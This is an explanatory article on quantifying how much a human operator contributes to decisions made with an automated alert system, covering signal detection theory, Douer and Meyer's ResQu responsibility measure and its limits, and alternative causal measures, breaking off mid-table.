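# Measuring what a human operator adds to decisions made with an automated alert system

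## What is being measured when a person works with an alert system?

An alert system is an automated classifier that sorts cases into signals, which call for action (such as a fraud, a fault or a tumour), and noise, which does not. Banks use these systems to monitor transactions, hospitals use them to monitor patients' vital signs, and aircraft have them on the flight deck. Often a person, the operator, makes the final decision. The operator sees whether the system has raised an alert, looks at any other evidence, and then either accepts the case (treats it as signal and acts on it) or rejects it as noise.

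The outcome depends on both the operator and the alert system, and several numerical methods can be used to calculate how much of it comes from the operator. The most useful for alert systems is the Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) model, which Douer and Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, described in a 2018 preprint, *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. Other methods measure how much having a person make the decisions improves them, or determine whether a particular outcome would have been different had the person acted differently.

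The question becomes pressing after a failure. Suppose the system raised an alert, the operator dismissed it, and the case turned out to be a signal. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) recounts a roughly similar case at the Swiss bank UBS, whose staff did not act on an internal warning before a trader's unauthorised deals cost it over 2 billion dollars. Investigators of such a case know that the alert was right and that the operator had the last word, but those facts are not enough to attribute the loss to the operator. Many alert systems raise a lot of false alarms, so operators dismiss alerts routinely and are often right to. The operator may also have had good evidence that this alert was false. The investigators need to work out how much the operator contributed to the loss, which depends on what "responsible" means and on what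 they compare the event with.

### Four things "responsible" can mean

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the different meanings of "responsible" in 1968 with a story about a sea captain, which Deborah Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* reprints. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers, meaning that he had a duty to them. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning that he caused it. He maintained that the winter storms were responsible, which is also a claim about causes. The courts held him legally responsible, and he was morally responsible for the deaths.

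Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, adapt Hart's scheme to automated systems and give conditions for each sense:

- *Role responsibility* consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position.
- *Liability* exposes someone to legal sanction. In negligence, for example, the person must have owed a duty of care, breached it, and caused the harm by doing so.
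- *Moral responsibility* requires that the person caused the outcome, acted voluntarily and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Blame requires, on top of that, that they fell short of some duty.
- *Causal responsibility* requires only that the person was a cause of the outcome.

Causing an outcome is normally necessary for liability and moral responsibility (an employer's liability for its staff is a partial exception), but it is never enough for blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch that sets off an explosion. If they had no reason to expect the explosion, it is doubtful that they are to blame, even though they certainly helped cause it. Experimenters also separate causation from responsibility, as in *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing an automated system, where participants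 rated causality and moral responsibility as separate items.

ResQu and related measures quantify causal responsibility. They bear on whether an operator neglected a duty or deserves punishment, but they cannot show either. Douer and Meyer want such a measure because an operator's role may not match their causal influence on outcomes. An operator may have full authority to override every alert and still hardly affect the distribution of outcomes, for instance because the system is so much better at the task that a sensible person nearly always follows it. The organisation can then hold the operator accountable for results to which they contributed very little.

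The philosophers' notion differs from the engineers', however. Porter and colleagues use a threshold test: something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. An operator who has the last word and rejects a signal passes that test easily. The manager who set the staffing level or the engineer who tuned the alert may well pass it too. A test that so many people pass is of limited help in finding out how large the operator's part was. The same problem arises in tort law, where the doctrine of comparative responsibility divides damages among the parties in proportion to their contributions, which requires a measure that comes in degrees.

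### Compared with what?

Any statement about how much someone contributed compares what happened with something that did not happen, though people often leave the comparison unstated. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) makes it explicit by defining an action's degree of blameworthiness only relative to some alternative action. When an operator works with an alert system, three comparisons are natural.

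- *Take away the operator.* Act automatically on every alert and on nothing else, and see what the outcome would have been.
- *Take away the alert, or reverse it.* Keep the operator and the operator's own evidence, and ask what the operator would have done with no alert system at all, or with silence in place of the alert.
- *Put another competent operator in the same seat.* Give a different qualified person the same alert and the same evidence, and ask whether they would have chosen differently.

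The answers can differ even for a single event. In the example of the dismissed alert, removing the operator would have prevented the loss, because the alert was right. But if the operator's own evidence pointed firmly towards noise, a competent colleague would also have dismissed the alert, so replacing the operator with that colleague would not have prevented the loss. The first comparison helps decide whether a person should make the final call in this job at all, and the second helps decide whether this operator did it badly.

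Quantifying any of these comparisons requires a model of how well the operator and the alert system each distinguish signals from noise.

### Signal detection

Signal detection theory provides that model. It treats the alert system and the operator as two detectors assessing the same case. In *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) list as one of the theory's advantages that the same metric applies to people, machines and the two combined. The signal can also be defined in different ways. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), it is a correct piece of advice from an AI, which the person must distinguish from incorrect advice.

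A detector observes some feature of a case, such as how unusual a transaction looks or how dense a shadow on a scan is, and reduces it to a number. Signals tend to produce higher numbers than noise, but the two overlap, so a middling number could come from either. The simplest version of the theory assumes that the numbers follow two bell curves of equal width, one for noise and one for signals. Detection sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the detector can't distinguish signals from noise. The curves overlap less as d′ increases.

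All calculations from here on use the figures from an example in Douer and Meyer's 2023 paper. The base rate, the share of all cases that are signals, is 0.2. The alert system has a d′ of 2.0 and the unaided operator has a d′ of 1.5, so the system is a somewhat better detector. On a scale where noise centres on 0, signals centre on 2.0 for the alert system and on 1.5 for the operator.

To turn its number into a label, a detector compares it with a cutoff and labels everything above the cutoff as signal. Four outcomes can follow:

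| | Detector labels it signal | Detector labels it noise |
|---|---|---|
| **Case is a signal** | true positive | false negative (a miss) |
| **Case is noise** | false positive (a false alarm) | true negative |

The true positive rate is the share of signals that the detector labels as signal, and the false positive rate is the share of noise cases that it labels as signal. These two rates are enough to describe a detector, because the false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate and the true negative rate is one minus the false positive rate. Lowering the cutoff raises both the true and false positive rates, so the detector catches more signals but also raises more false alarms. Only a higher d′ can improve one rate without making the other worse.

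### Where to put the cutoff

The best cutoff depends on what the different mistakes cost. In the running example either correct decision pays +10, a false positive costs 10 and a miss costs 20. (The paper once prints the payoff for a miss as 20, without the minus sign, but calculates with −20.)

Suppose the probability of a signal, given all the evidence, is p. Accepting the case has an expected payoff of 10p − 10(1 − p), and rejecting it has an expected payoff of −20p + 10(1 − p). Accepting is better when 30p > 20(1 − p), or p > 0.4. An operator with these payoffs should accept a case even when it is somewhat more likely to be noise than a signal, because a miss loses 20 and a false alarm loses only 10.

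The same rule can be put in terms of the evidence. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a signal equal the odds given by the base rate multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observed number is for a signal than for noise. The payoffs fix how high the final odds must be. Moving the base rate to the other side of the inequality gives the lowest likelihood ratio at which accepting pays, which the theory calls the response criterion, β:

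$$\beta = \frac{1-P}{P}\cdot\frac{V_{TN}-V_{FP}}{V_{TP}-V_{FN}}$$

P is the probability of a signal before any observation, and the four V's are the payoffs for true negatives, false positives, true positives and false negatives. β rises when signals are rarer or false alarms have worse payoffs, and falls when misses have worse payoffs. In the example, β is 4 × 20/30, or about 2.67.

When the bell curves have equal width, the cutoff is d′/2 + ln β/d′, the point where the likelihood ratio equals β. (The 2018 paper puts zero halfway between the curves, so its cutoffs are lower by d′/2.) The alert system's cutoff is 1.49. About 69 percent of signals (the true positive rate) and 7 percent of noise cases (the false positive rate) lie above it. The best cutoff for the operator working unaided is 1.40.

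### What an alert is worth

An operator who sees an alert wants to know how likely it is to be true, which is a different quantity from the true positive rate. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

$$P(\text{signal}\mid\text{alert}) = \frac{P\cdot TPR}{P\cdot TPR+(1-P)\cdot FPR}$$

Out of 1,000 cases, 200 are signals and the system flags 139 of them. The other 800 are noise, and it flags 54 of those. That makes 193 alerts, of which 139 are true, so the probability that an alert marks a signal is 0.72. (Starting from the rounded rates gives 0.71.) The absence of an alert lowers the probability of a signal from the operator's initial 20 percent to a little under 8 percent, since 61 of the 807 cases without an alert are signals.

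The figure of 0.72 depends on both the alert system and how common signals are where it is used. If the same system, with the same cutoff, is used where only 1 case in 100 is a signal, then out of 1,000 cases it flags about 7 of the 10 signals and about 67 of the 990 noise cases. Only about 9 percent of its alerts are then signals, even though the detector is as good as before. A designer who knew how rare the signals were would raise the cutoff, and the system would miss more of them.

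This is one reason to be careful about blaming people for ignoring alerts. Intensive care staff get very many alarms that need no response, and Douer and Meyer note that bank anti-fraud systems still produce too many false positives. In the setting with the 9 percent alerts, an operator who dismisses most of them may be doing the job well.

### One operator, two cutoffs

An operator has two sources of information, the alert (or its absence) and their own evidence, e. The rational way to combine them is to use the alert to update the probability of a signal before considering e. An alert raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.72, and silence lowers it to about 0.08. Using these values instead of the base rate in the formula for β gives two cutoffs, one after an alert and one after silence. The last two columns below show the shares of signals and of noise cases that the operator accepts with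 these cutoffs.

| Situation | Starting probability | β | Cutoff | Signals accepted | Noise accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alert system | 0.20 | 2.67 | 1.40 | 54% | 8% |
| After an alert | 0.72 | 0.26 | −0.15 | 95% | 56% |
| After silence | 0.08 | 8.1 | 2.15 | 26% | 2% |

The gap between −0.15 and 2.15 is wider than the distance between the operator's own noise and signal curves. After an alert, the operator should accept even a case with an observation of 0, the average for noise. That observation lowers the probability of a signal only from 72 to 45 percent, and the payoffs favour acting on anything above 40 percent. After silence, even an observation that is exactly average for a signal is not enough to justify acting.

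So an operator who accepts more readily after an alert isn't necessarily being lazy or deferential, because using the same cutoff with and without an alert would ignore the information the alert provides. But under the rule, the operator should still go against the alert when their own evidence is below −0.15.

Multiplying the two pieces of evidence together is correct only if they err independently, meaning that among signals, and likewise among noise cases, the alert carries no information about what the operator will observe. Douer and Meyer suggest the case of a machine and a person relying on different physical properties, such as an object's electromagnetic and optical signatures. Independence is easy to break, however, and a fraud analyst who rereads the same transaction fields that the system has already scored would be counting some of the evidence twice. The model also assumes that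 the operator knows the base rate and the system's error rates and calculates correctly with them. It is therefore a benchmark, and how close real people come to it is an empirical question.

### The event

In an incident like the one that opened this discussion, the example's system raised an alert. The operator observed e = −1.5, which is low even for noise, and rejected the case. The case was a signal, and the miss carried a penalty of 20.

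An observation of −1.5 lies below all three cutoffs in the table, so an operator following the rule would have rejected this case whether the system gave an alert, gave no alert, or was absent.

For some other observations, removing an alert and reversing it would lead to different decisions. If e = 1.8, an operator working unaided should accept the case, because 1.8 is above the cutoff of 1.40. If the system is present but silent, the operator should reject it, because silence is evidence of noise and raises the cutoff to 2.15. Anyone who asks what the operator would have done "without the alert" therefore has to say whether they mean removing the alert or replacing it with silence.

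### Where the method came from

Research on people working with alarms is several decades old and developed around cockpits, control rooms and factories. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a paper on warnings of conflicts between aircraft, traces it to Pollack and Madans in 1964. Their result is that two independent detectors that pass on all their evidence can reach a combined sensitivity of at most the square root of the sum of their squared d′ values. This maximum is 2.5 for the running example. An alert passes on only a yes or a no, so the pair usually falls below the maximum.

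In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) then analysed what they called the alerted monitor, an operator who examines a case once an automatic subsystem has flagged it. They showed that the cutoff designers usually chose, which gave the subsystem the best results on its own, is not the best one for the subsystem and the operator together. The running example follows the usual practice, because its cutoff of 1.49 is ideal for an alert system that works alone. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) credit Robinson and Sorkin (1985) with the idea that the operator should use different cutoffs depending on whether the system has issued an alert.

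That research was about how well the pair performs. ResQu used the same model of the two detectors to measure how much the human contributes to the result. The 2018 preprint, published in a journal in 2020, combined a standard division of automated work into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out) with information theory, which measures uncertainty. Its measure, the average human share, is the fraction of the uncertainty about the decisions that remains once the alert is known. Douer and Meyer intended it for designers and regulators comparing systems not yet deployed, and their worked example was an autonomous weapon that needs a person's involvement before it engages a target. The 2019 paper tested the model's predictions against the behaviour of participants in two laboratory experiments.

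An average over many decisions does not help investigate a single one, because one event does not reveal the distributions needed to calculate the average. The 2023 paper therefore added two measures for a single past decision. The evidence share measures how much the operator's own evidence, rather than the alert, shaped the final probabilities. The reasonableness score measures how close the chosen action was to the best one, given what the operator knew at the time.

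## Over many decisions, what share of the outcome is the person's own?

Suppose a bank logs every alert from its fraud detection system and what the analyst did in response. After a year, the log holds thousands of decisions, and a regulator wants to know how far they were the analyst's own. If the analyst accepted every flagged transaction and rejected all the others, a one-line rule could have made the same decisions. If the decisions bear no relation to the alerts, the alert system seems to have contributed nothing. The average human share measures the cases in between by how well someone who saw only the alerts could have predicted the decisions.

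### Uncertainty in bits

The measure uses entropy, information theory's standard measure of uncertainty. For a variable X that can take several values with probabilities p(x), the entropy in bits is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A decision that always goes the same way has an entropy of 0 because its outcome is certain. In the running example, a case's status as signal or noise has an entropy of 0.72 bits. This is lower than for a coin toss because only a fifth of cases are signals, so "noise" is a fairly safe guess.

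Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains once someone knows Y. To find it, calculate the entropy of X separately for each value of Y and average the results, weighting each by how often that value of Y occurs. A shortcut gives the same answer:

$$H(X\mid Y) = H(X,Y) - H(Y)$$

H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair, treating each combination of X and Y as a separate outcome. The mutual information of X and Y, H(X) − H(X|Y), is the amount by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X. It has no direction, so it can be the same whether Y influences X, X influences Y, or something else influences both.

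### From four stages to one fraction

Douer and Meyer combined the four stages of automated work with an older model by Conant, in which every variable in a system sends information to other variables. The person and the automated system each have their own version of the first three stages:

- *Acquisition.* The world is in one of several states, such as "fraud" or "no fraud", and has a number of measurable features. The system records values Y₁ to Yₘ for these features and the person records X₁ to Xₘ. Either may be blind to some of them.
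- *Analysis.* Each turns its measurements into probabilities for the possible states, Yₐ for the system and Xₐ for the person. One party's results can feed into the other's analysis.
- *Action selection.* Each picks a preferred action, Yₛ or Xₛ.
- *Implementation.* A single action, Z, takes place. The design of the system determines how Z depends on the two preferences. An emergency brake in a car may override the driver, while an alert system leaves the choice to the operator.

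The average human share is the fraction of the uncertainty about Z that remains for someone who knows everything on the system's side:

$$Resp(Z) = \frac{H(Z\mid Y_1,\dots,Y_m,Y_a,Y_s)}{H(Z)}$$

The formula counts whatever the system's variables leave undetermined as the person's share, because the model contains no other source of randomness. The fraction is 0 when those variables completely determine the action and 1 when the action is statistically independent of them. The "outcome" here is the action taken, such as blocking a payment, and the formula does not measure whether that action was right.

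With a binary alert the expression becomes much shorter. The alert system passes on a single label, Y, which is either an alert or silence. The operator has the last word, so the action that takes place is the operator's decision, X. That leaves

$$Resp(Z) = \frac{H(X\mid Y)}{H(X)} = \frac{H(X,Y)-H(Y)}{H(X)}$$

Anyone with a log of alerts and decisions can calculate this without finding out which cases were really signals.

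### The share in the running example

We apply the error rates from the previous section to 1,000 cases. The system flags 139 signals and 54 noise cases. After an alert, the operator accepts 95 percent of the signals (about 132) and 56 percent of the noise cases (about 30). The system gives no alert for the other 61 signals and 746 noise cases, and the operator accepts about 16 of those signals and 12 of those noise cases.

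| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 162 | 31 | 193 |
| **Silence** | 28 | 779 | 807 |
| **Total** | 190 | 810 | 1,000 |

Dividing the entries by 1,000 gives the probabilities. The entropy of the four combinations, H(X,Y), is 1.005 bits, and the entropy of the alert, H(Y), is 0.709 bits. Subtracting leaves 0.296 bits of uncertainty about the decision once the alert is known. The entropy of the decision, H(X), is 0.701 bits, so the average human share is 0.296/0.701, or about 42 percent.

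The operator's decision is harder to predict when there is an alert than when there isn't. The operator accepts 84 percent of cases with an alert, which leaves 0.64 bits of uncertainty about the decision, and 3 percent of cases without one, which leaves 0.22 bits. But cases without an alert are about four times as common, so they account for more of the total uncertainty, about 0.17 of the 0.296 bits.

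The 42 percent is a share of the entropy in the operator's decisions, not of the number of decisions. This operator goes against the alert system in only 59 of 1,000 cases, or about 6 percent, rejecting 31 flagged cases and accepting 28 unflagged ones. The entropy share is much larger because entropy depends on how predictable the decisions are, and even a modest number of departures makes a fairly one-sided decision much harder to predict.

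### What raises and lowers the share

Douer and Meyer used the model to predict the share for different pairs of detectors, assuming a rational operator who knows the alert system's error rates. Their first proposition is that the share rises with the operator's d′ and falls with the alert system's. This is because a more sensitive alert system moves the two cutoffs further apart, so the operator's own evidence is less often strong enough to overrule it, while a more sensitive operator moves them closer together. With the example's alert system, the share is 20 percent for an operator with a d′ of 1.0, 42 percent at 1.5 and 55 percent at 2.0.

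The operator's share of the outcome can be roughly estimated from the ratio of the operator's sensitivity to the alert system's. Douer and Meyer found that the share drops below 20 percent when the system is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is very close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. An operator who is more than three times as sensitive as the system is almost fully responsible by their measure.

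The operator's share also depends on how sensitive the two detectors are, not only on the ratio of their sensitivities. The share is 74 percent when both have a d′ of 0.6 and 55 percent when both have a d′ of 2.0. A poor alert gives the operator little reason to change a decision, even when the operator's own evidence is poor too.

All of these figures apply only when the operator and the designer of the alert system weigh errors in the same way. If the designer worried about false alarms and set a high cutoff, but the operator's employer cares mostly about misses, silence is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong than it would be with a lower cutoff, and the operator has to rely more on their own evidence. Douer and Meyer calculated that when the alert system is three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share is under 10 percent if their response criteria, β, are similar, and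 between 40 and 50 percent if the operator's β is more than ten times larger or smaller than the system's. A disagreement about the base rate has the same effect, because β also depends on the base rate. The effect is larger when the alert system is only one and a half times as sensitive as the operator and neither is a very good detector. When the operator is three times as sensitive as the alert system, the operator's share is so high that disagreement hardly changes it.

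A designer could therefore raise the operator's share by making the alert system worse or by tuning it for the wrong payoffs. The share does not measure whether the operator's contribution improves the decisions; determining that requires comparing payoffs.

### A place in the loop

Policies on automated weapons, and increasingly on other systems, require a "human in the loop". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of human involvement in AI systems, gives a strict definition, under which a person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. An operator who has to confirm every alert meets this condition. But if the operator confirms every alert and never acts on anything else, the average human share is zero, because anyone who sees the alert can predict what the operator will do.

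Douer and Meyer conclude from such cases that simple demands to keep a person in the loop "can be misleading and futile", because giving someone a role doesn't ensure that they will have much influence on what happens. They expect the problem to grow as automated systems outperform people at more tasks and organisations employ operators mainly to satisfy a regulation. Those operators might lose motivation, intervene more than they should in order to feel useful, or blame themselves unfairly after an accident.

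They compare two versions of their autonomous weapon. One attacks a target only if the operator authorises it, and the other attacks unless the operator aborts. The model gives the operator the same share in both, because the same variables describe them and it ignores the time a decision takes. The two versions probably differ more in practice. Saad and Meyer (2025), in *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*, adapted the model to account for how users are told about the automation's role. In a test of the adapted model with 400 participants, people contributed less when they supervised the automation's decisions than when it advised them.

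The argument about the loop depends on the share being a good measure of influence. That is hard to dispute for a weak operator with an excellent alert system, but the measure has problems for other operators.

### Three operators the alert does not influence

We can test a measure of influence on cases where the right answer is obvious, such as the example's alert system paired with three operators whose decisions it cannot affect.

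Someone who decides every case by tossing a fair coin has a share of 100 percent, because knowing the alert does not reduce the uncertainty about what they will decide. The figure is correct as a measure of the alert's influence, but a high share does not necessarily mean that the person was meaningfully involved.

An operator with the usual d′ of 1.5 who never looks at the alert and uses the unaided cutoff of 1.40 has a share of 91 percent, even though the alert has no more influence here than it had on the coin. This operator accepts 41 percent of the cases with an alert and 11 percent of those without one, so knowing whether there was an alert makes the decision somewhat easier to predict.

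A perfect detector, who always recognises a signal and never mistakes noise for one, has a still lower share, only 66 percent. Yet this person would make the same decisions without the alert. The decision has an entropy of 0.722 bits. Knowing whether there was an alert reduces this to 0.478 bits, because a signal is present in 72 percent of cases with an alert and only 8 percent of cases without one.

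The alert system and the operator both track the same fact. A fraudulent transaction tends to set off the alert and look suspicious to the analyst, so the two agree more often than they would by chance, even if neither affects the other. The formula attributes all of this agreement to the alert system. It equals one minus Theil's uncertainty coefficient, a standard measure of how strongly two variables are associated, and variables can be associated because they share a cause.

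The log is not enough to distinguish the two possibilities. A clerk with no evidence could accept a random 41 percent of the cases with an alert and a random 11 percent of the rest. The clerk would produce the same table as the operator who never looks at the alert, and so the same share of 91 percent. But the clerk does respond to the alert, because if only the alert changed and each random draw stayed the same, about three in ten of the clerk's decisions would change.

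Shortening the general formula has the same weakness. The general formula includes the system's measurements, such as the exact score it gave a transaction, while the short one includes only the label. The operator never sees the score, so it can influence the decision only through the label. But knowing the score makes the operator's decision easier to predict, because it gives more information about whether the case is a signal. Conditioning on the score would therefore lower the share below 42 percent, even though the operator would see and do exactly the same things.

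### The gap in the published proof

The same confusion affects Douer and Meyer's second proposition, which concerns R, the alert system's d′ divided by the operator's. Under this proposition, the share approaches 0 as R grows without limit and 1 as R shrinks to 0.

The proof of the second half starts from the combined sensitivity of the pair, which is at least the operator's own d′ and at most the square root of the sum of the two squared d′ values. As R approaches 0, these limits converge, so the alert adds almost nothing to what the operator can achieve alone, and a rational operator will decide almost entirely on their own evidence. The argument is sound up to this point. The next step is to conclude that the decision becomes statistically independent of the alert, which would make H(X|Y) equal to H(X) and the share equal to 1.

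That step doesn't follow, because an operator can stop using the alert and still agree with it, as the perfect detector does. If the alert system's d′ stays at 2.0 while the operator's d′ rises, R approaches 0 and the share approaches 66 percent. The share is 64 percent when the operator's d′ is 3.0 and 66 percent by the time it reaches 5.0.

The proposition does hold if R falls because the alert system deteriorates while the operator's d′ stays at 1.5. As the alerts lose all their information, the share approaches 100 percent, because the operator and the system then agree only by chance. The limit therefore depends on which detector changes. The share can also be close to zero at a low R if both detectors are extremely good. If the alert system has a d′ of 6 and the operator a d′ of 60, R is only 0.1, but the share is under 2 percent because both are right almost every time and so almost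 always agree.

The graphs in the 2018 preprint do not show the problem because Douer and Meyer plotted only d′ values from 0.6 to 3. In that range, an operator can be three times as sensitive as the alert system only if the system's d′ is 1 or less. Such a weak alert matches the truth so loosely that even a perfect detector would have a share of 92 percent, which looks close to full responsibility.

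The proof that the share always rises with the operator's d′ also assumes that when the operator gives the alert less weight, the decision depends less on it. In the running example, the calculated shares do rise with d′, but they level off well below 100 percent.

### Reversing the alert

To separate influence from agreement, we have to ask what the operator would have decided if the system had stayed silent instead of giving an alert, or the reverse, with the case and the operator's own evidence unchanged. If the decision would have been different, the system influenced it in that case.

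In the running example, the decision depends on the alert system only when the operator's own evidence lies between the two cutoffs, −0.15 and 2.15. Within that range, the operator accepts after an alert and rejects after silence. Below it the operator always rejects, and above it the operator always accepts. About 69 percent of signals and 54 percent of noise cases fall within the range, which comes to 57 percent of all cases when weighted by the base rate. In the other 43 percent, the operator makes the same decision with or without an alert.

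The 43 percent is close to the average human share of 42 percent only by coincidence, as a comparison with other operators using the same alert system shows.

| Operator | Average human share | Decisions that survive a reversed alert |
|---|---|---|
| Rational, d′ = 1.0 | 20% | 18% |
| Rational, d′ = 1.5 (running example) | 42% | 43% |
| Rational, d′ = 2.0 | 55% | 62% |
| Rational, d′ = 3.0 | 64% | 86% |
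| Perfect detector | 66% | 100% |
| Never looks at the alert, d′ = 1.5 | 91% | 100% |
| Tosses a coin | 100% | 100% |

The two measures give nearly the same result for weak operators but diverge as operators improve, because a skilled operator would agree with a good alert system even without being influenced by it. The average human share is therefore most misleading for the best operators, whose contribution it understates.

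A low share alone does not show that the operator is a formality. When an operator with a d′ of 1.0 uses an alert system with a d′ of 3.0, the operator's share is about 2 percent, and reversing the alert would change 97 percent of the decisions. Here the operator does add very little, as Douer and Meyer maintain. In the earlier example of two extremely good detectors, the operator's share was also under 2 percent, but reversing the alert would change practically none of the operator's decisions.

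Reversing the alert also has limitations. The coin-tosser still scores 100 percent, because the test detects only whether the alert matters, not whether the person exercises judgement. The 57 and 43 percent also don't divide the credit between the operator and the alert system. When the evidence is 1.0 and there is an alert, the operator accepts, but would have rejected without the alert. The operator would also have rejected, despite the alert, if the evidence had been −1.0. Both the alert and the evidence made a difference to that decision, and there is no obvious way to split it between them.

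The calculation also assumes that the operator still trusts the alerts as much as before. Someone who discovered that half the alerts were deliberately false would soon stop paying attention to them. A log of alerts and decisions is not enough for the calculation. An analyst needs either a model of the operator's evidence, as in the example, or an experiment that shows operators an alert in some cases and none in others, regardless of what the system detected. Withholding real alerts from a nurse on a ward would be dangerous, so such experiments should be run in a simulator.

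### Other ways to measure causal influence

The difference between observing an alert and imposing one is a standard topic in research on causality. In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) point out that mutual information can be positive between two variables that don't affect each other if they share a cause, and they discuss several alternatives.

The simplest measure is the average causal effect, which is the difference between how often something happens when one switches a possible cause on and when one switches it off. If every case in the running example came with an alert, the operator would accept 64 percent of them. If every case came with silence, the operator would accept 6 percent. The difference is the same 57 percentage points as before. In the log, the operator accepts 84 percent of cases after an alert and 3 percent after silence. This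 81-point difference is larger because the cases with an alert contain far more signals, which the operator would have been more inclined to accept anyway.

The average causal effect can miss an influence that works in both directions. Suppose an alert caused an operator to accept half of all cases and reject the other half, and that without the alert the operator would have made the opposite decision in every case. The average effect would be zero, although the alert determined every decision. Counting the individual decisions that change avoids this problem. The two methods agree for an operator who follows the rule, because an alert only ever makes acceptance more likely.

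Janzing and colleagues prefer to measure the strength of a causal link by cutting it. Their example is a vaccine that elderly people request more often and that protects them less well. To cut the link between wanting the vaccine and receiving it, one would hand out the same number of doses at random. The strength of the link is how far the actual probability distribution is from the randomized one, measured by relative entropy. For an alert system, one would show the operator alerts at random in the usual 19 percent of cases. In the running example, the link from the alert to the decision then has a strength of 0.44 bits. The strength is zero for the coin-tosser, the perfect detector and the operator who never looks at the alert, which is correct because the alert doesn't influence any of them.

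All of these measure the alert's influence on the operator. Another option is to measure directly what the operator adds. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2020) do this for chains of causes in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*. For example, a train may be late partly because it waited for another late train. Its intrinsic contribution to later delays includes only the delay it added itself. To calculate this contribution, they write the final result as a function of independent random inputs, one for each link in the chain, and work out how much learning each input reduces uncertainty about the result. Since that reduction depends on which inputs are already known, they average over every order of learning them.

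The decision in the running example has three such inputs: whether the case is a signal, the random error in what the alert system observes, and the random error in what the operator observes. The method attributes about 56 percent of the uncertainty about the decision to the case, 24 percent to the alert system's errors and 20 percent to the operator's errors.

This avoids crediting the alert system with information that came from the case, but it counts only error as the operator's contribution. A perfect detector would contribute zero, because the decision would depend only on the case, and the coin-tosser would contribute 100 percent. The measure may suit a railway studying delays, but it describes skilled judgement poorly. Janzing and colleagues argue that different notions of causal influence coexist for good reasons, since the effect of an action always depends on the alternatives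 it is compared with.

### When the operator changes

Calculating the average human share from a log requires the process to be stationary, meaning that its probabilities don't change over time, and ergodic, meaning that one long record is representative of the whole process. Real logs often don't meet these conditions, because operators learn and get tired, designers adjust cutoffs, and fraudsters change their methods.

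Combining periods in which the operator behaves differently can give a badly wrong share. If an operator follows the alert every morning and does the opposite every afternoon, the alert determines every decision within each half of the day, and the operator's share is zero in both. But if both halves have the same number of cases and the same alert rate, the operator accepts half the cases with an alert and half of those without one over the whole day, so the share calculated for the day is 100 percent. A more realistic operator might follow the rule for half a shift, with a share of 42 percent, and then become tired and copy the alert, with a share of zero. The average of the two shares is 21 percent, but the combined log gives 25 percent.

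Douer and Meyer recommend restricting the calculation to periods when behaviour is stable, as they did in the laboratory by excluding trials in which participants were still learning. Where that is impossible, they suggest repeating the calculation at different times to see whether the result stabilises, and checking how much it changes under different assumptions.

The model is also limited because it treats each decision as a single step, while many decisions develop gradually. An air traffic controller or a nurse may lean one way, see an alert, gather more evidence and then reconsider. *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* (Saad and Meyer, 2023) presents a model for decisions whose parameters change as they unfold. This model uses causation strength instead of the entropy ratio, and the paper applies it to a case where an operator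 sorts items into two categories.

They found that an alert system must be highly sensitive to have much influence on the operator. But an operator who is also highly sensitive is unlikely to abandon their original position, however good the system is.

Saad and Meyer also found that the operator's responsibility can be very sensitive to changes in their detection ability, for example through fatigue, an effect they call a "Responsibility Cliff". In the simpler model, suppose fatigue lowers the d′ of the operator in the running example from 1.5 to 1.0, and the operator adjusts to it rationally. The average human share then falls from 42 to 20 percent, even though the operator's job and authority haven't changed. The proportion of decisions that a reversed alert would change rises from 57 to 82 percent.

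## Does the person make the decisions better?

An organisation that employs an operator usually wants to know whether the operator makes better decisions than the alert system would alone. Added value measures this, unlike the average human share. It is the gain in expected payoff from having the operator decide instead of letting the alert system decide alone.

An operator can have a high human share and a negative added value. With the running example's payoffs, an operator who tosses a coin averages −1.00 per case, while acting on every alert and on nothing else averages 7.08. The coin-tosser has an average human share of 100 percent but an added value of −8.08.

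| Operator using the example's alert system | Average human share | Payoff per case | Added value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies every alert | 0% | 7.08 | 0 |
| Rational, d′ = 1.0 | 20% | 7.19 | 0.11 |
| Rational, d′ = 1.5 (running example) | 42% | 7.59 | 0.51 |
| Perfect detector | 66% | 10.00 | 2.92 |
| Never looks at the alert, d′ = 1.5 | 91% | 5.95 | −1.13 |
| Tosses a coin | 100% | −1.00 | −8.08 |

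A rational operator who knows the error rates never has a negative added value, because they can always copy the alert. Real operators can have one. The operator who never looks at the alert is a fairly believable example, since this person can be competent and work honestly but still cost the organisation 1.13 per case.

### Four arrangements

Rejecting every case earns 10 on the 80 percent that are noise and loses 20 on the 20 percent that are signals, which averages 4.00. Accepting a signal instead turns −20 into +10, a gain of 30. Accepting a noise case turns +10 into −10, a loss of 20. Weighting these by how common signals and noise are gives the expected payoff of any way of deciding:

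$$\text{payoff per case} = 4 + 6\,TPR - 16\,FPR$$

| Who decides | Signals accepted | Noise accepted | Payoff per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (always reject) | 0% | 0% | 4.00 |
| Operator alone | 53.8% | 8.0% | 5.95 |
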